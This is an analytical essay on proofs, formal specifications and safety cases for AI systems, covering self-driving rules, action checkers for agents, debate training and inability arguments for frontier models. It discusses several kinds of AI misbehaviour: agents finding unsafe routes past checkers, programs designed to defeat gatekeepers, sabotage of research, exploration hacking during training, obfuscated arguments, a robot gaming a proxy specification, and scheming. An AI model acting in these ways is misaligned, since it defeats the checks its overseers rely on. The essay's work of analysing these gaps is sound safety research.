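AI judges in the Verus study missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. Suppose that 30 out of 100 specifications are faulty, and that a judge catches three quarters of them and wrongly rejects none of the others. It would accept about 78 specifications, and about one in ten of those would be faulty. Such a judge would be useful to a developer looking for bugs, but its approval would be a weak basis for claiming that a dangerous system is safe.

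### Models that follow the textbook

A sound specification doesn't help if the AI has proved it about the wrong program. In the two machine-code projects, the proofs are about the actual instructions. In other projects, a language model often reads the source code and writes its own mathematical description of it, and the proof is about that description.

SysMoBench tests how well AI models describe real systems. One of these is Etcd, a database that runs on several computers and keeps them in agreement using a published method called Raft. SysMoBench's researchers asked Claude to describe the part of Etcd that does this. According to Tolmach and Klaus, Claude essentially reproduced the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. Claude's description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

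A second example, from a system named ZooKeeper, involves a subtler mistake. Computers in ZooKeeper vote for a leader and can change their votes. The real code keeps only the latest vote from each computer, but the AI-written model also kept the old ones. With three computers, this can change the result:

```
Computer 1 votes for A
Computer 2 votes for A, then changes to B
Computer 3 votes for B

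Real code:         A has 1 vote,  B has 2     B has a majority
AI-written model:  A has 2 votes, B has 2     both have a majority
```

A proof about elections in this model may not apply to the real system. Descriptions written by leading AI models scored close to 100 per cent for correct syntax but only about 46 per cent for agreement with the actual code. A reviewer who sees a description load and run without errors therefore knows almost nothing about its accuracy.

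Inaccurate formal models can still be useful for finding bugs. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads development of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had an AI formalize some of the company's software. It produced 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Developers can confirm each bug in the real program, even if the formal model that led to it is inaccurate. They can't confirm the absence of bugs that way, so a safety case that relies on absence needs evidence that the formal model matches the code.

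### Naming what was proved

Keles wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and to state which properties of which program they have verified. When proofs took years of expert work, readers could assume that a researcher with a reputation to protect had chosen a worthwhile property. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, so readers can no longer assume this. Some software also has no exact definition of correctness. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, and there is no mathematical formula for the seat.

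Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, agree that the difficulty has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove. They point to seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code. Its proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input, and experts spent years on that specification. Claude's proofs cover far more code and took only weeks, but they show that the code does not crash, which is a much weaker property than doing exactly what it should.

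The optimists also have a good argument. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* contends that if AI makes verification cheap enough, security may no longer depend on racing to fix the next vulnerability. A patch removes one memory error, while a no-crash proof rules out every memory error that the entry point can reach on the modelled computer, including ones attackers haven't found yet. Kleppmann adds that AI also creates a need to verify more software, and would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people review it. This is already realistic for memory errors but not for correctness in general, because someone still has to write down what correct means and check that the specification matches the intention.

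These positions are compatible if the safety case states the property in full. For a phone that opens pictures from strangers, part of the case might look like this:

```
CLAIM: A hostile picture file cannot take over the phone
 |
 +-- Proof: the RISC-V test program has no memory errors
 |          for any file under 64 MB
 |
 +-- Subclaim: The phone's ARM version behaves in the same way
 |
 +-- Subclaim: The app calls the library as the test does
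 |
 +-- Subclaim: The app rejects files of 64 MB or more
 |
 +-- Subclaim: No logic bug gives a file control of the phone
```

The fourth line of support is easy to provide because a programmer can add a size limit in minutes. The second and third need testing or further proofs. The last is the hardest because a logic bug can give an attacker control without any memory error, and perhaps neither the library's developers nor the AI wrote down the rule it breaks.

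## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs that depend on a model of the world

A software library for images acts on little besides a computer's memory, so a proof about it needs little more than a model of the computer. A car or a household robot acts on roads and people, so a proof about its effects also needs a mathematical model of those surroundings. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed basing AI safety on such models. They argue that testers can always miss a serious failure, so dangerous AI systems should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power stations, and their developers should have to provide quantitative guarantees.

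### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks the AI system against the specification and produces a certificate that others can audit.

Write M for the world model, A for the AI system or one of its outputs, and φ for the safety specification. In the simplest case the certificate is a proof that

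M, A ⊢ φ

and otherwise it may be an upper limit on the probability that A violates φ in M. In Jackson's scheme, M is a written version of W, the facts about the world. The safety specification φ is closer to the requirement R than to the machine's specification S, because it concerns outcomes. The ten ACAS Xu properties, by contrast, concerned only a network's inputs and outputs.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would give if they worked:

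| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges assess safety | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
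| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Test templates with random contents |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated search for failures from outside the system |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by humans | The same search, also using the system's internal states |
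| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what a finite run has missed |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, including outright proof |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

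"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. A developer can mix levels within one system, for example by using a rigorous model of the sensors and a looser one of human behaviour. However, a high level for one component can't make up for a low level for another. A level 9 proof about a level 1 driving simulator gives an exact result about the simulator, but that result may not hold on a real road if the simulator is inaccurate.

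### Gaps in each part

The verified property is "A satisfies φ in M", which stays true however badly M describes the world. Only the step from the model to the hazard depends on M being accurate. A mistake in the world model therefore counts as a relevance gap rather than a false assumption under the rule used for the Warsaw landing.

Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a world model that covers all potential effects relevant to the safety specification. This condition still allows the model to omit effects that the specification leaves out. Suppose the specification for a household robot requires only that it never strike a person. The model needs the positions of people and of the robot's arm, but it can omit a box that the robot leaves on the stairs. A proof that the robot meets the specification can then be correct even if someone trips over the box.

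The model should also include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a specification proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.0001, this is about 0.90 for 1,000 steps and 0.37 for 10,000. The value of ε has to come from evidence about how well the model fits the world, not from the proof.

Specifications raise a different problem because nobody has a formula for harm, so developers look for a proxy they can define and measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may track harm well in normal situations and fail once a capable system optimises for it. For example, a care home might specify that its fall alarm must not go off. A robot could satisfy this by preventing falls or by moving the alarm buttons out of reach, and a proof that the alarm will stay silent would hold in either case.

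Even the verifier's guarantee can be true and irrelevant. The definition of guaranteed safe AI allows asymptotic guarantees, which describe what a search would achieve with unlimited time. If an input has 64 bits and the verifier tries a million inputs a second, full coverage takes about 585,000 years. The theorem that the search eventually finds every failure is correct, but an operator learns almost nothing from it about a system that goes into service next month. This is a good reason to require level 8, where the developer knows how much a finite run has left unchecked.

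### A provably safe following distance

David Manheim, in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, gave a concrete example to answer critics who thought proofs were useless in the physical world. His plan for self-driving cars combines a provably secure operating system kernel, sensors with known failure rates, and driving rules that come with a proof that a car obeying them does not cause crashes.

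The rules come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at the driving-technology company Mobileye. Its first rule is not to hit someone from behind. If the front car suddenly brakes hard, the rear car must have enough room to notice, brake and stop. The smallest safe distance is

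d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + ρa)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative, where

- vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ is the rear car's response time before it brakes
- a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time
- b is the gentlest braking that the rear car then applies
- B is the hardest braking that the front car applies

Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s²:

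```
Rear car, before braking:   20 x 0.5 + 0.5 x 3 x 0.5^2  =  10.4 m
Rear car, while braking:    21.5^2 / (2 x 4)            =  57.8 m
Front car, while braking:   20^2 / (2 x 8)              =  25.0 m

Safe distance:              10.4 + 57.8 - 25.0          =  43.2 m
```

The proof that a car following the rule never hits the one in front is by induction. While the distance is at least d, the rear car may drive freely. Once the distance falls below d, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a for the response time, and must then brake at b or more until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The definition of d rules out a collision in between, so the argument carries over from one safe moment to the next.

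*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a machine-checked proof of the lengthwise part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine control decisions with physical motion. It also converts the model into Python code while preserving the safety proof. The rule comes directly from the hazard and accounts for the motion of both vehicles.

### Ice, stronger brakes and an undetected car

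The result holds for cars that behave as the formula assumes. The next table starts both cars 43.2 metres apart at 20 m/s and changes one fact at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The rear car stops just short of the front car |
| The front car brakes at 10 m/s² | The rear car hits it at about 6 m/s |
| Ice limits the rear car's braking to 2 m/s² | The rear car hits the stopped front car at about 15 m/s |
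| The rear car never detects the front car and keeps its speed | The rear car hits the stopped front car at 20 m/s |

The first two changes concern the parameters. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) explain in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* why nobody can be sure of their values. Most vehicles cannot brake harder than about 10 m/s², but new tyres or better brakes can raise the limit. The rear car's braking may be weaker than expected because of worn brakes, a puddle, a downhill slope or a tight bend, where the tyres use some of their grip for turning.

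Koopman and colleagues also found collisions that the formula misses. The original proof assumes that the front car has the stronger brakes, so the cars are closest either at the start or when both have stopped. If the rear car instead brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², with the other values unchanged, the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car gains 0.9 metres during its response time and another 1.5 metres before it slows to the front car's speed. If the cars start less than 2.4 metres apart, they collide partway through braking, even though the formula places the rear car behind the front car at the end. Koopman and colleagues added a second equation for such cases, where the formula fails because the proof's assumption about the brakes is false.

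The undetected car is a relevance gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that responds properly will not hit the one in front. The proof doesn't depend on what the car's cameras can see, so it still holds when a car with a faulty camera drives into a queue of traffic. If a developer states the property as "this car never hits the car in front", the proof has to assume perfect detection, and a missed car reveals a false assumption rather than a relevance gap. The original wording is better for a safety case because it leaves detection as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

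Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do offer an argument for detection. They propose three sub-systems that use different technology, with a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each one misses a danger with probability at most p in an hour, and raises a false alarm with probability at most p, then

P(combined error) ≤ 6cp²

where c measures how far the sub-systems tend to fail together, and c = 1 if they are independent. To get the error below one in a billion hours with c = 1, each sub-system needs p of about 0.000013, or one error of each kind in 77,000 hours. Developers could then test each one on about 100,000 hours of driving instead of a billion.

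The saving depends on c, which is much harder to test than p. If all three sub-systems always missed the same dangers, the combined system would miss one every 77,000 hours, about 13,000 times as often as intended. Testing can easily fail to reveal weaker dependence. If pairs of sub-systems failed together a thousand times as often as chance would predict, a 100,000-hour test would still have about a 95 per cent chance of showing no joint failure. The case for independence therefore rests mostly on engineering reasons. Radar copes with bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, for instance, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. These reasons are plausible but much weaker than the proof about distance.

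### Avoiding blame and avoiding collisions

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never causes an accident. They don't try to rule out all accidents, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop its neighbours from hitting it. By their definition, a driver who failed to respond properly under the rules is responsible. They also prove that there would be no collisions if every road user followed the rules.

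The choice of hazard therefore matters. Suppose a pedestrian steps out against a red light when an approaching car is too close to stop. Under the rules, the car must brake but is not responsible if it hits the pedestrian. The proof rules out the hazard "the car causes a collision", with "causes" defined by the rules, but not the hazard "the car hits a pedestrian". The first wording refers to the specification, which a hazard description should avoid.

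In some accidents, no one involved is clearly responsible. For example, a car follows another at a safe distance, and the car in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The following car can't swerve because there is traffic beside it, so it hits the stationary vehicle. The following driver was entitled to assume that the car ahead was also keeping a safe distance. The driver who swerved broke the rules but was not in the collision.

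Manheim defends the narrower aim by arguing that nobody blames a human driver for crashing after a vandal has removed a stop sign. A car could guarantee that other people's actions cause no harm only if it controlled everyone else. This is a fair reply to people who expect absolute safety, but a regulator deciding whether to allow such cars would still want to know how many people they will hit.

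The original version of Manheim's post claimed that cars following RSS would only have accidents if their sensors were wrong. A commenter pointed to slippery roads, misread road layouts and pedestrians, and Manheim changed "have" to "cause". Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, objected more generally that a car has to recognise when it is facing something new, and that no method can guarantee this for every animal, vehicle and toddler it might meet. He suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. Manheim agreed and changed the title.

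Koopman and colleagues show how to shrink them by dividing driving conditions into many small sets, such as dry and flat or icy and steep, and proving a safe distance for each. In the example above, d is 43 metres if the rear car can brake at 4 m/s² and 101 metres if ice limits it to 2 m/s². The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly identified its driving conditions. Engineers can gather evidence about this directly, and the car can keep the longer distance when the conditions are unclear.

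### Objections to the wider programme

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing library, objects that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI largely accept this, but reply that the proof doesn't need to be about the parameters, because the verifier can check a plan or piece of code that an opaque AI proposes. Manheim likewise suggests letting an unverified AI drive while a simple, verified program blocks any command that would break the rules. This is a good answer where someone can state the rule precisely. One commenter doubted that it would work for driving, and expected the program either to restrict the car so much that it drove badly or to allow actions that nobody could prove safe.

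Hatfield-Dodds's second objection is that a world model does not solve the problem because "you've just moved it around a bit". Developers still have to convince others that the model matches reality, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Other critics add that physics, chemistry and biology do not have anything close to a complete set of formal rules on which to build such a model.

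Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this criticism and gave three replies:

- Every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least writes them down.
- A model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by an appropriate amount.
- An AI that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict their effects, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible.

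The first reply is right, and it also supports doing the threat analysis that Hatfield-Dodds prefers, since analysts can look for flaws in a written model. The third is less convincing. An AI might have an accurate model that no human can audit, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and easy to interpret. An AI can also do harm by accident, which doesn't require accurate predictions.

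Supporters also point out that a model can be true without being precise. The RSS proof, for instance, covers any braking by the front car up to B, so it does not require a prediction of how hard that car will brake. But a broader model can require too much caution. If the rear car allowed for a front car that could stop instantly, the safe distance at 20 m/s would rise from 43 to 68 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that such driving would prevent a normal flow of traffic. Critics doubt that anyone can write a model of human psychology that is broad enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful.

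Supporters and critics agree most about chatbots. Supporters concede that ordinary conversation is too open for a formal safety specification, and recommend the approach for fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Critics complain that advocates use these fields to show that the approach is feasible, but use the dangers of general-purpose AI to show that it is needed. The complaint is justified when an advocate makes both arguments, because a proof about a grid controller gives no reason to trust a chatbot.

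### Screening DNA orders

The dispute is sharpest over machines that make DNA to order. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that such machines be required to verify formally that their products are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replied that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because so much of human biology is still unknown.

Others have proposed narrower properties. Manheim mentions a guarantee that every order has gone through screening, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. These proposals differ greatly in what they require:

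| Property | What the proof needs | Relevance to the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The machine makes nothing without a completed screening check | A model of the machine and its software | Depends on how good the check is |
| The machine makes nothing on a list of known dangerous sequences | The same, and the list | Covers known dangers only |
| The machine makes nothing that could harm people | A model of how any sequence affects the human body | Covers the whole hazard |

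The first two properties are realistic and useful. People want the third, but biologists can't yet write the model it depends on. A cautious rule could refuse everything that experts don't already know to be harmless, but it would also refuse some valuable medicines. The danger for a safety case is that a reader mistakes a proof of the first property for a proof of the third.

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety, because machine learning will keep outperforming explicit software at some tasks, and a tool that only gives advice becomes an agent once somebody adds a loop that carries out the advice. Manheim's claims are compatible with this, since they concern particular systems and do not address whether AI in general will be safe.

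### Checkers that approve or block an agent's actions

Developers already build a modest version of the verifier for AI agents, which are language models that use software tools or control robots to carry out tasks. A checker inspects each action the agent proposes, such as a payment or a file change, and blocks it if it breaks a rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to write such rules, check plans against them and enforce them.

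Most of these checkers judge single actions or very short sequences, but the hazard usually depends on the whole task. Suppose an agent may make payments of up to £1,000, and its owner wants to avoid losing more than £1,000 to a mistake:

```
Payment 1:  £900    within the limit  ->  approve
Payment 2:  £900    within the limit  ->  approve
Payment 3:  £900    within the limit  ->  approve

Total:      £2,700
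```

A proof that the checker blocks every payment above £1,000 would be correct, but the owner would still lose £2,700. A limit on the total would solve the problem in this example because the owner can state the harm as a sum, but few harms are so easy to state.

Dantas and colleagues report a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers. A checker blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Repeated attempts may partly explain this. If each unsafe attempt independently has a 6 per cent chance of getting past the checker, an agent that makes ten attempts has a 46 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

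The 5 per cent figure needs careful reading. The measure counts a task only if the agent finishes it correctly and breaks no rule along the way:

safe success rate = tasks completed correctly and safely ÷ all tasks

An agent that refused every task would score zero and harm nobody. A low score therefore shows that the checker did not produce an agent that was both useful and safe, but it does not show how often customers suffered harm. The share of tasks that ended in an unsafe result would be more relevant to a safety case.

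The result also comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main conclusions the lowest certainty rating, so further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. In another study, checking household agents' actions as they happened reduced unsafe actions by 65 per cent. No method in the review was at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the meaning of the original rules and able to preserve the agent's usefulness. Writing the rules is also a bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models correctly translated only 25 to 34 per cent of ordinary-language descriptions into a formal planning language.

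### A theorem on finite rulebooks

Better rules would improve these checkers, but no finite set of rules can certify every safe program. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proved this for a gatekeeper that reads an AI-written program and decides whether it may run. Each of the gatekeeper's verdicts must come with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Consider this program:

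```
n = 4
repeat forever:
    if n is not the sum of two primes:
        perform the forbidden action
    n = n + 2
```

The program is safe if and only if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which was an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote. A gatekeeper that certified the program as safe would have proved the conjecture.

The general proof uses the same idea. For any computation, someone can write a program that runs it and performs the forbidden action if it ever finishes. With a rulebook that certified every safe program, a gatekeeper could therefore identify every computation that never finishes, and could identify the others by waiting for them to finish. The gatekeeper could then determine whether any given computation finishes, but Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this.

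Pérez-Acle considers three rules separately:

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every safe program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes, by watching for long enough | No |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Longer rulebooks cover more rule-abiding programs but never all of them, because any correct rulebook of n bits leaves out some rule-abiding program about n bits long. With a time limit, the gatekeeper can answer every question by running the program until the limit. But a gatekeeper that is always right will need essentially the whole limit for some programs.

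The theorem is less damaging to guaranteed safe AI than its title suggests. A gatekeeper can refuse any program without a proof of safety, so it never has to decide whether the difficult ones are safe. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can still work from a checkable list if the list contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, though it will turn away some harmless programs. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the theoretical obstacle rarely mattered, but it did matter for programs designed to defeat the gatekeeper. The result therefore matters more to developers who suspect that an AI is trying to get past the checks than to those who worry only about ordinary mistakes.

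Even a gatekeeper that could evaluate every program would enforce only the rules it was given. If those rules forbid only deleting a database, a certified program may still fill the database with wrong figures.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put the 2024 proposal into practice has been Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) first led by David "davidad" Dalrymple. It has since focused more on verified software and hardware. ARIA cancelled the second phase of Technical Area 2, which would have paid a dedicated team to develop the machine learning that the programme needed. The agency explained in November 2025 that it did so because Dalrymple had come to expect ordinary progress in AI to supply many of these abilities soon (ARIA, 2025). The machine-code proofs that AI systems wrote in 2026 support that expectation.

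ARIA put more effort into Technical Area 1, the tools for writing models and specifications and checking proofs. This was sensible, because better AI makes proofs easier to produce but does not settle which model or specification to use. According to *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, the programme will turn these tools into open infrastructure and move towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. In it, Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper and is now programme director, recalls that the first version aimed to show that frontier AI could have real economic impact in business- and safety-critical fields.

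ARIA is backing eight new projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. The projects' targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A call for further proposals, which ARIA reviews quarterly, should add a few more projects.

The new focus makes the linking claims easier to support because a program's surroundings are mostly a processor and other software, which engineers can describe far more completely than a road or a human body. The 2024 paper also suggested using guaranteed safe AI to diagnose disease and stabilise the climate, where a proof would depend on models of the human body and the Earth's climate.

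## Safety cases for frontier models: established results and the harms they are cited against

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, mostly rely on tests because ordinary conversation is too open-ended for a formal specification. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that AI developers find out what a model can do after they have trained it, unlike in older engineering fields such as aircraft design, where designers specify how a part must behave before they build it.

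The simplest safety case for a frontier model is an inability argument, which holds that the model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one that divides this claim into capability "red lines" and offers evidence that the model crosses none of them, but the paper doesn't claim that such a case would be sound. Like a proof, a test score can have a relevance gap if it is correct but the claim linking it to the hazard fails.

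### From a test score to a claim about cyberattacks

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks in detail. It gets from the hazard to a test as follows:

1. Divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which resemble past attacks, and novel ones.
2. For conventional attacks, list risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the AI helps a "technical non-expert" find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could.
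3. Choose proxy tasks that stand in for the real attack. These are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system.
4. Set a threshold based on how well an apprentice would do.
5. Test the model, both as an agent working alone and as an assistant to people.

```
CLAIM: The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk
 |
 +-- Conventional attacks
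 |     +-- The model cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level
 |           +-- It scores below the threshold on the proxy tasks
 |                 +-- Evidence: test results
 |
 +-- Novel attacks
       +-- Evidence: monitoring after release
       +-- Evidence: a procedure for revising the safety case
       +-- Evidence: an emergency protocol
```

The test shows only that the model scored below the threshold. The claim about conventional attacks follows only if the risk models are complete, the tasks and thresholds reflect real attacks, the test set-ups match how attackers would use the model, and the testers got the best performance out of it. The template states each of these conditions as a separate claim. A reviewer who is 90 per cent sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be about 66 per cent sure that all four hold.

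Goemans and colleagues describe several ways these claims can fail even when the score is correct. Commercial pressure may lead testers to choose tasks the model does badly on. A government with a private collection of software weaknesses could train the model further and get better results than the testers did. A cautious threshold helps with the second problem, because the model can then improve somewhat without becoming dangerous.

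The template also recommends checking the easiest risk models, since an AI model that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. This reasoning is sensible for human attackers, who usually learn the basics first, but an AI model may not acquire its skills in the same order.

### A claim with evidence and no argument

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise this whole line of work from the viewpoint of traditional safety engineering. Safety engineers begin by identifying hazards and build the safety case throughout the life of the system. Feakins and colleagues argue that frontier safety cases mostly come after development and present a model as safe because its developer can't find anything wrong with it at deployment. They compare this with aircraft engines, where bird-strike tests are one step in showing that an engine is safe,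 but most of the case rests on engineers' design decisions.

One of their examples is the claim about novel cyberattacks in the template above. Its authors attach three pieces of evidence directly to the claim, with no argument to explain why the evidence supports it. Written out, the missing argument might be:

- Monitoring will reveal a novel attack before it does unacceptable harm.
- The developer will then withdraw the model.
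- Withdrawing the model will stop the attack.

A developer could have excellent monitoring and a detailed emergency protocol even if all three statements were false. Goemans and colleagues recognized this, listing as defeaters that harm could happen faster than monitoring can catch it and that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down. They also note that nobody can effectively withdraw an open-source model, because other people have copies. Including these points in the argument would have shown readers that the evidence is about the developer's preparations, while the claim is about attacks.

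The example is good, but the broader criticism fits this template less well. For conventional attacks, the template does start from attackers and targets before moving to tests. Monitoring is also a reasonable response to novel attacks, since nobody can write a test for an attack they haven't imagined. Feakins and colleagues instead start from two hazardous events, one of which is a model that hides its real aims, and gather evidence from development, deployment and afterwards. This makes it harder to overlook a hazard, but the evidence comes from existing research, and someone still has to argue that it applies to the model in question.

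### What the proofs about debate cover

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) centre a safety case on theory about a training method, where earlier sketches relied on test results. They imagine an AI company using a slightly superhuman model as a research agent. The hazard is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by producing false results that staff can't recognise as false.

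In training by debate, two AI systems argue about an answer, a judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The aim is a game whose equilibrium is honest. In an equilibrium, neither debater can do better by changing strategy.

Some strong results about debate already existed. If the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can reach the right answer to an enormous class of problems, including many that no realistic computer could solve. Real debaters have limited power, and this allows a dishonest strategy that researchers call an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. A small case shows the idea:

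```
Claim: 8,051 is prime

Subclaim 1: no number from 2 to 30 divides it     true
Subclaim 2: no number from 31 to 60 divides it    true
Subclaim 3: no number from 61 to 89 divides it    false (83 x 97 = 8,051)
```

The list can stop at 89 because a number that isn't prime has a divisor no larger than its square root. When the number has four digits, the honest debater finds the false subclaim at once. When it has thousands of digits, both debaters may know that it isn't prime and still be unable to find which subclaim is false. If the honest debater has to name the faulty step to win, the dishonest one can't lose.

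In prover-estimator debate, the prover breaks its answer into subclaims and the estimator gives each a probability. If one subclaim is false but no feasible computation can tell it from the true ones, the estimator can slightly lower its probability for every subclaim instead of finding the false one. The rewards are designed so that the prover gains nothing by hiding the flaw.

Buhl and colleagues wrote before the details of this protocol were public, and they set out what a safety case would need to prove about any such game:

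- **Efficiency:** A pair of models can reach an approximate equilibrium with realistic computing power. For this protocol, Bob should need at most a polynomial factor more than Alice.
- **Accuracy:** At that equilibrium, the answers match those of an ideal process, M, to within small errors. M would explore every argument and counterargument and ask a judge about each line of debate. It would be far too expensive to run.

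The accuracy result is useful only when small errors don't change the final answer, a condition called stability. Suppose a conclusion requires all 100 of its subclaims to be true, and Bob gives each a probability of 0.99 instead of 1. If the subclaims are independent, the probability of the conclusion drops to about 0.37. If the conclusion requires only half of them, its probability stays close to 1. When a question is unstable, prover-estimator debate returns no answer, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

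### From the debate game to a safe research agent

Both proofs are about a game. To conclude that the research agent won't sabotage anything, a developer also has to show that:

1. **Training reached the equilibrium.** It may stop at a worse one, or the models may avoid trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them, which is known as exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out and call it a major gap.
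2. **M finds the truth.** Some good research judgements come from long experience and are hard to defend step by step. A debater might also use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and prover-estimator debate has no check for this.
3. **The judges are reliable.** Random mistakes should average out in training, but shared human biases won't. The judge in the sketch is also a simulation of a human, which has to be accurate.
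4. **The agent stays honest after release.** The developer keeps training it on debates about its actual work, so that its error rate stays below a limit ε.
5. **An error rate of ε can't lead to unacceptable harm.**

The proofs don't depend on any of these five claims, so a failure in one of them is a relevance gap by the rule used for the Warsaw landing. For example, if training stalls before it reaches the equilibrium, the theorem about the equilibrium is still true even though the agent invents its data.

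The last claim depends heavily on where the agent works. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the number of steps between training updates, T the total number of steps and ε′ the error rate at equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, could then be at most of the order of

ρk√T + ρε′T

Dividing by T gives the average loss per step, ρk/√T + ρε′. The first term shrinks as the agent keeps working, but the second doesn't. A small ε′ therefore gives little assurance if one decision can cause a disaster. The sketch keeps ρ low by placing the agent in a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends out something like a research paper. The developers then reset everything. Buhl and colleagues accept that this probably won't be possible for the most dangerous systems.

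Even in the data centre, an average error rate does not show how errors are distributed across runs. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, ε is 0.001 and effective sabotage takes at least ten bad actions. If errors are independent, about one run in nine million would contain that many. But the average would be the same if one run in ten contained ten bad actions and the others contained none. Frequent retraining might break up such clusters, but the safety case still needs evidence about how errors cluster as well as how often they occur.

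Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong argument for alignment from their sketch. They leave blank the evidence for stability and the evidence that exploration hacking is the main way for training to go wrong. These acknowledged gaps make it hard to mistake the theorem for a safety guarantee, but readers could easily do so if a developer quoted the theorem alone.

### Whether every path to harm needs stealth

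Google DeepMind's scheming-inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared in a 2025 paper by Phuong and colleagues, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that the developer didn't intend. The argument is short:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which includes knowing how people oversee it.
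- Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.
- So it can't cause severe harm.

The logic is valid, but the tests support only the second line. If the first line, the linking claim, is false, a model could fail every stealth test and still do great damage.

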